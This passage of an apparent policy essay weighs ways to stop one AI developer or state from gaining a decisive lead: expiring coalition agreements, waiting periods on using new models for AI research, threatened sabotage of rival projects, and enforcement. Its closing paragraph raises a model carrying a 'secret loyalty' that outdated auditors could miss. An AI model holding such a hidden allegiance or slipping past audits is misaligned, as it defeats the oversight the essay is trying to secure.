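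It also proposes that the first agreement expire after a set number of years, so that members have to renegotiate it. The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, which began under an interim agreement in 1964 and adopted a permanent one in 1973. An expiry date makes sense when nobody knows what institutions will be needed, but Intelsat's members still had plenty of bargaining power when they renegotiated. If an AI project gave its host country a decisive advantage before the agreement expired, the other members would have little left to bargain with.

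Forethought's coup report suggests agreements like the one Britain and the United States made at Quebec in 1943, in which each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This precedent is less encouraging, because Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when the Americans had working bombs and the British had none. A partner in an AI project would be in a stronger position if it had its own copy of the weights and data centres able to run them.

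A coalition could also alarm the countries it left out. It might include the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and outsiders would then lose one of their few means of bargaining for access. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. It recommends offering them large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. But the coalition would be promising to respect weaker countries' sovereignty after it had gained overwhelming power, which is a clear example of the commitment problem.

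### Slowing the leader

If AI systems doing AI research are likely to create a large gap, one answer is to limit how fast companies automate that research. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The reason for acting together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company thinks it can slow down alone.

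In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release, and developers couldn't pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. The most novel part is a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

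The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. He calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Whether such a wait would reduce the capability gap depends on who has to obey it. Suppose a follower is four months, or about 120 days, behind the leader. The table shows how long the leader can use a new model for AI research before the follower can do the same with an equally good one:

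| Length of wait | Only the leader waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 106 days | 120 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 120 days |

A 90-day wait that applies only to the leader removes three-quarters of its lead, while Anthropic's 14-day wait removes about an eighth. If everyone has to wait, the leader keeps its full lead, although slower progress should leave less time for a small lead to become overwhelming.

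A follower that ignored the rule could eventually overtake the leader. If each new model delayed the leader by the full length of the wait, a follower four months behind would catch up after two models if the wait were 60 days, or during the second model's wait if it were 90 days. The actual delay would be shorter because the leader's researchers could keep working with their previous model and, under Anthropic's version of the rule, use the new one for safety and security work.

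Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so followers could catch up freely until they got close, when they would have to wait. This should keep the leading companies bunched together, which is what supporters of diffusion want. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a smaller lead gives companies more reason to cut corners on safety, so the law would have to hold when the companies were almost level.

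#### Whether followers would comply

China is the most important follower that an American law wouldn't bind. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it. For each new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up at most a sixth to a half of that lead. On Raschka's index, China is at most about three months behind, so a single 90-day wait could use up almost all of the lead.

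Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers while American ones wait, and he wants the two governments to cooperate on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. China may see the combination of export controls and cooperation as an attempt to preserve American dominance. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Tighter chip controls would also slow Chinese open models, which would hinder the spread of AI capability.

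American rivals may not comply either. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown impossible and said that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. But approving of an essay does not commit them to slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, points out that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for progress in its Gemini models one day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement.

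Some critics think the proposal is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A delay of 14 days per generation would add only 84 days in total, while the wait that Amodei recommends for everyone would add a much more useful 12 to 18 months. This difference is good evidence that a company won't slow down very much on its own.

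#### Other uses of a new model

The waiting period restricts only research on more capable AI. A chief executive who wanted to seize power could use a new model for hacking or political strategy on the day it was ready. The rule makes future capability gaps smaller but doesn't prevent exclusive access to an existing model.

Some safety measures widen the gap in AI access between a company's insiders and everyone else. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. If its staff keep using an unreleased model in the meantime, the pause extends their lead. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also held back full internal use of one frontier model, a restriction that narrows the gap. A law meant to prevent concentration of power would need to limit internal use as well as release, or give auditors access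 to the model while its public release is on hold.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain a leader without a treaty. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

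Unlike shared access, this strategy doesn't give dangerous models to anyone new. It also doesn't require states to trust one another. But a rival has to recognise the danger in time, which is much harder with AI than with a nuclear attack. Automated AI research could run in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers, and most of the progress might be in software, which satellites can't detect. A rival that waits for proof may find that the leader has become too strong to sabotage, but acting early might start a war over a project that would never have produced a decisive advantage.

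Sabotage may only delay the leader, which can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. A leader that expected an attack would have reason to hide its work and spread it across many sites, which would make its rivals more nervous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities to limit casualties, and communicating more clearly about what would provoke an attack. Clear limits would help, but states would have to agree on a sign of danger that they could all observe.

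Other countries could also use threats to demand a share of the technology instead of trying to stop it. Forethought suggests that they might threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, until the leader gave them its model weights. Withholding parts is less dangerous than bombing and could end with several countries holding the same model, but it works only for countries that make something the leader can't replace quickly.

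Neither version protects citizens much from their own government. A president who used AI only to take over one country might not threaten foreign rivals enough for them to intervene, and some rivals might prefer a dictator they could deal with.

### Who would enforce the rules

Every arrangement described here fails if the strongest participant can ignore it. They depend on different enforcers:

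| Arrangement | Rule that has to hold | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for trusted bodies | The developer gives them its best model, not an older one | Regulators and courts, using evidence from auditors |
| Several military suppliers | No single AI project designs or controls most of the force | The legislature, through the military budget |
| A joint international project | Members keep their votes and access after it succeeds | Members with their own chips, data centres or weights |
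| A waiting period | No company uses a new model for AI research too early | A regulator with evaluators inside the companies |
| Threatened sabotage | No state tries to gain sole control | Rival states, through spying and attack |

The US government has already shown that it can restrain AI companies. Its export controls took Anthropic's models offline, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. But a waiting period that only the executive enforced would be a poor check on the executive, since the president could exempt a government project from it.

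Companies could make an agreement among themselves. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Verification would expose a company that cheated, but exposure alone might not stop one that expected to win. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

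A rule is harder for one official to disable when several parties can enforce it. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they meet it. State officials and injured parties could then still go to court if federal regulators stopped doing their job. A law on military suppliers could similarly require the army to report to committees that include the opposition, so that the president's party couldn't hide a violation by itself.

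These enforcers also need AI good enough to understand what they are inspecting. In the earlier example of a company with a six-month lead, a regulator using last year's models might be unable to tell whether the January model had a secret loyalty, or whether its owner was secretly using it to design a successor. The regulator and its auditors would need access to the new model from the first day the company used it, and a legal right to that access established before the company knew it was going to win.
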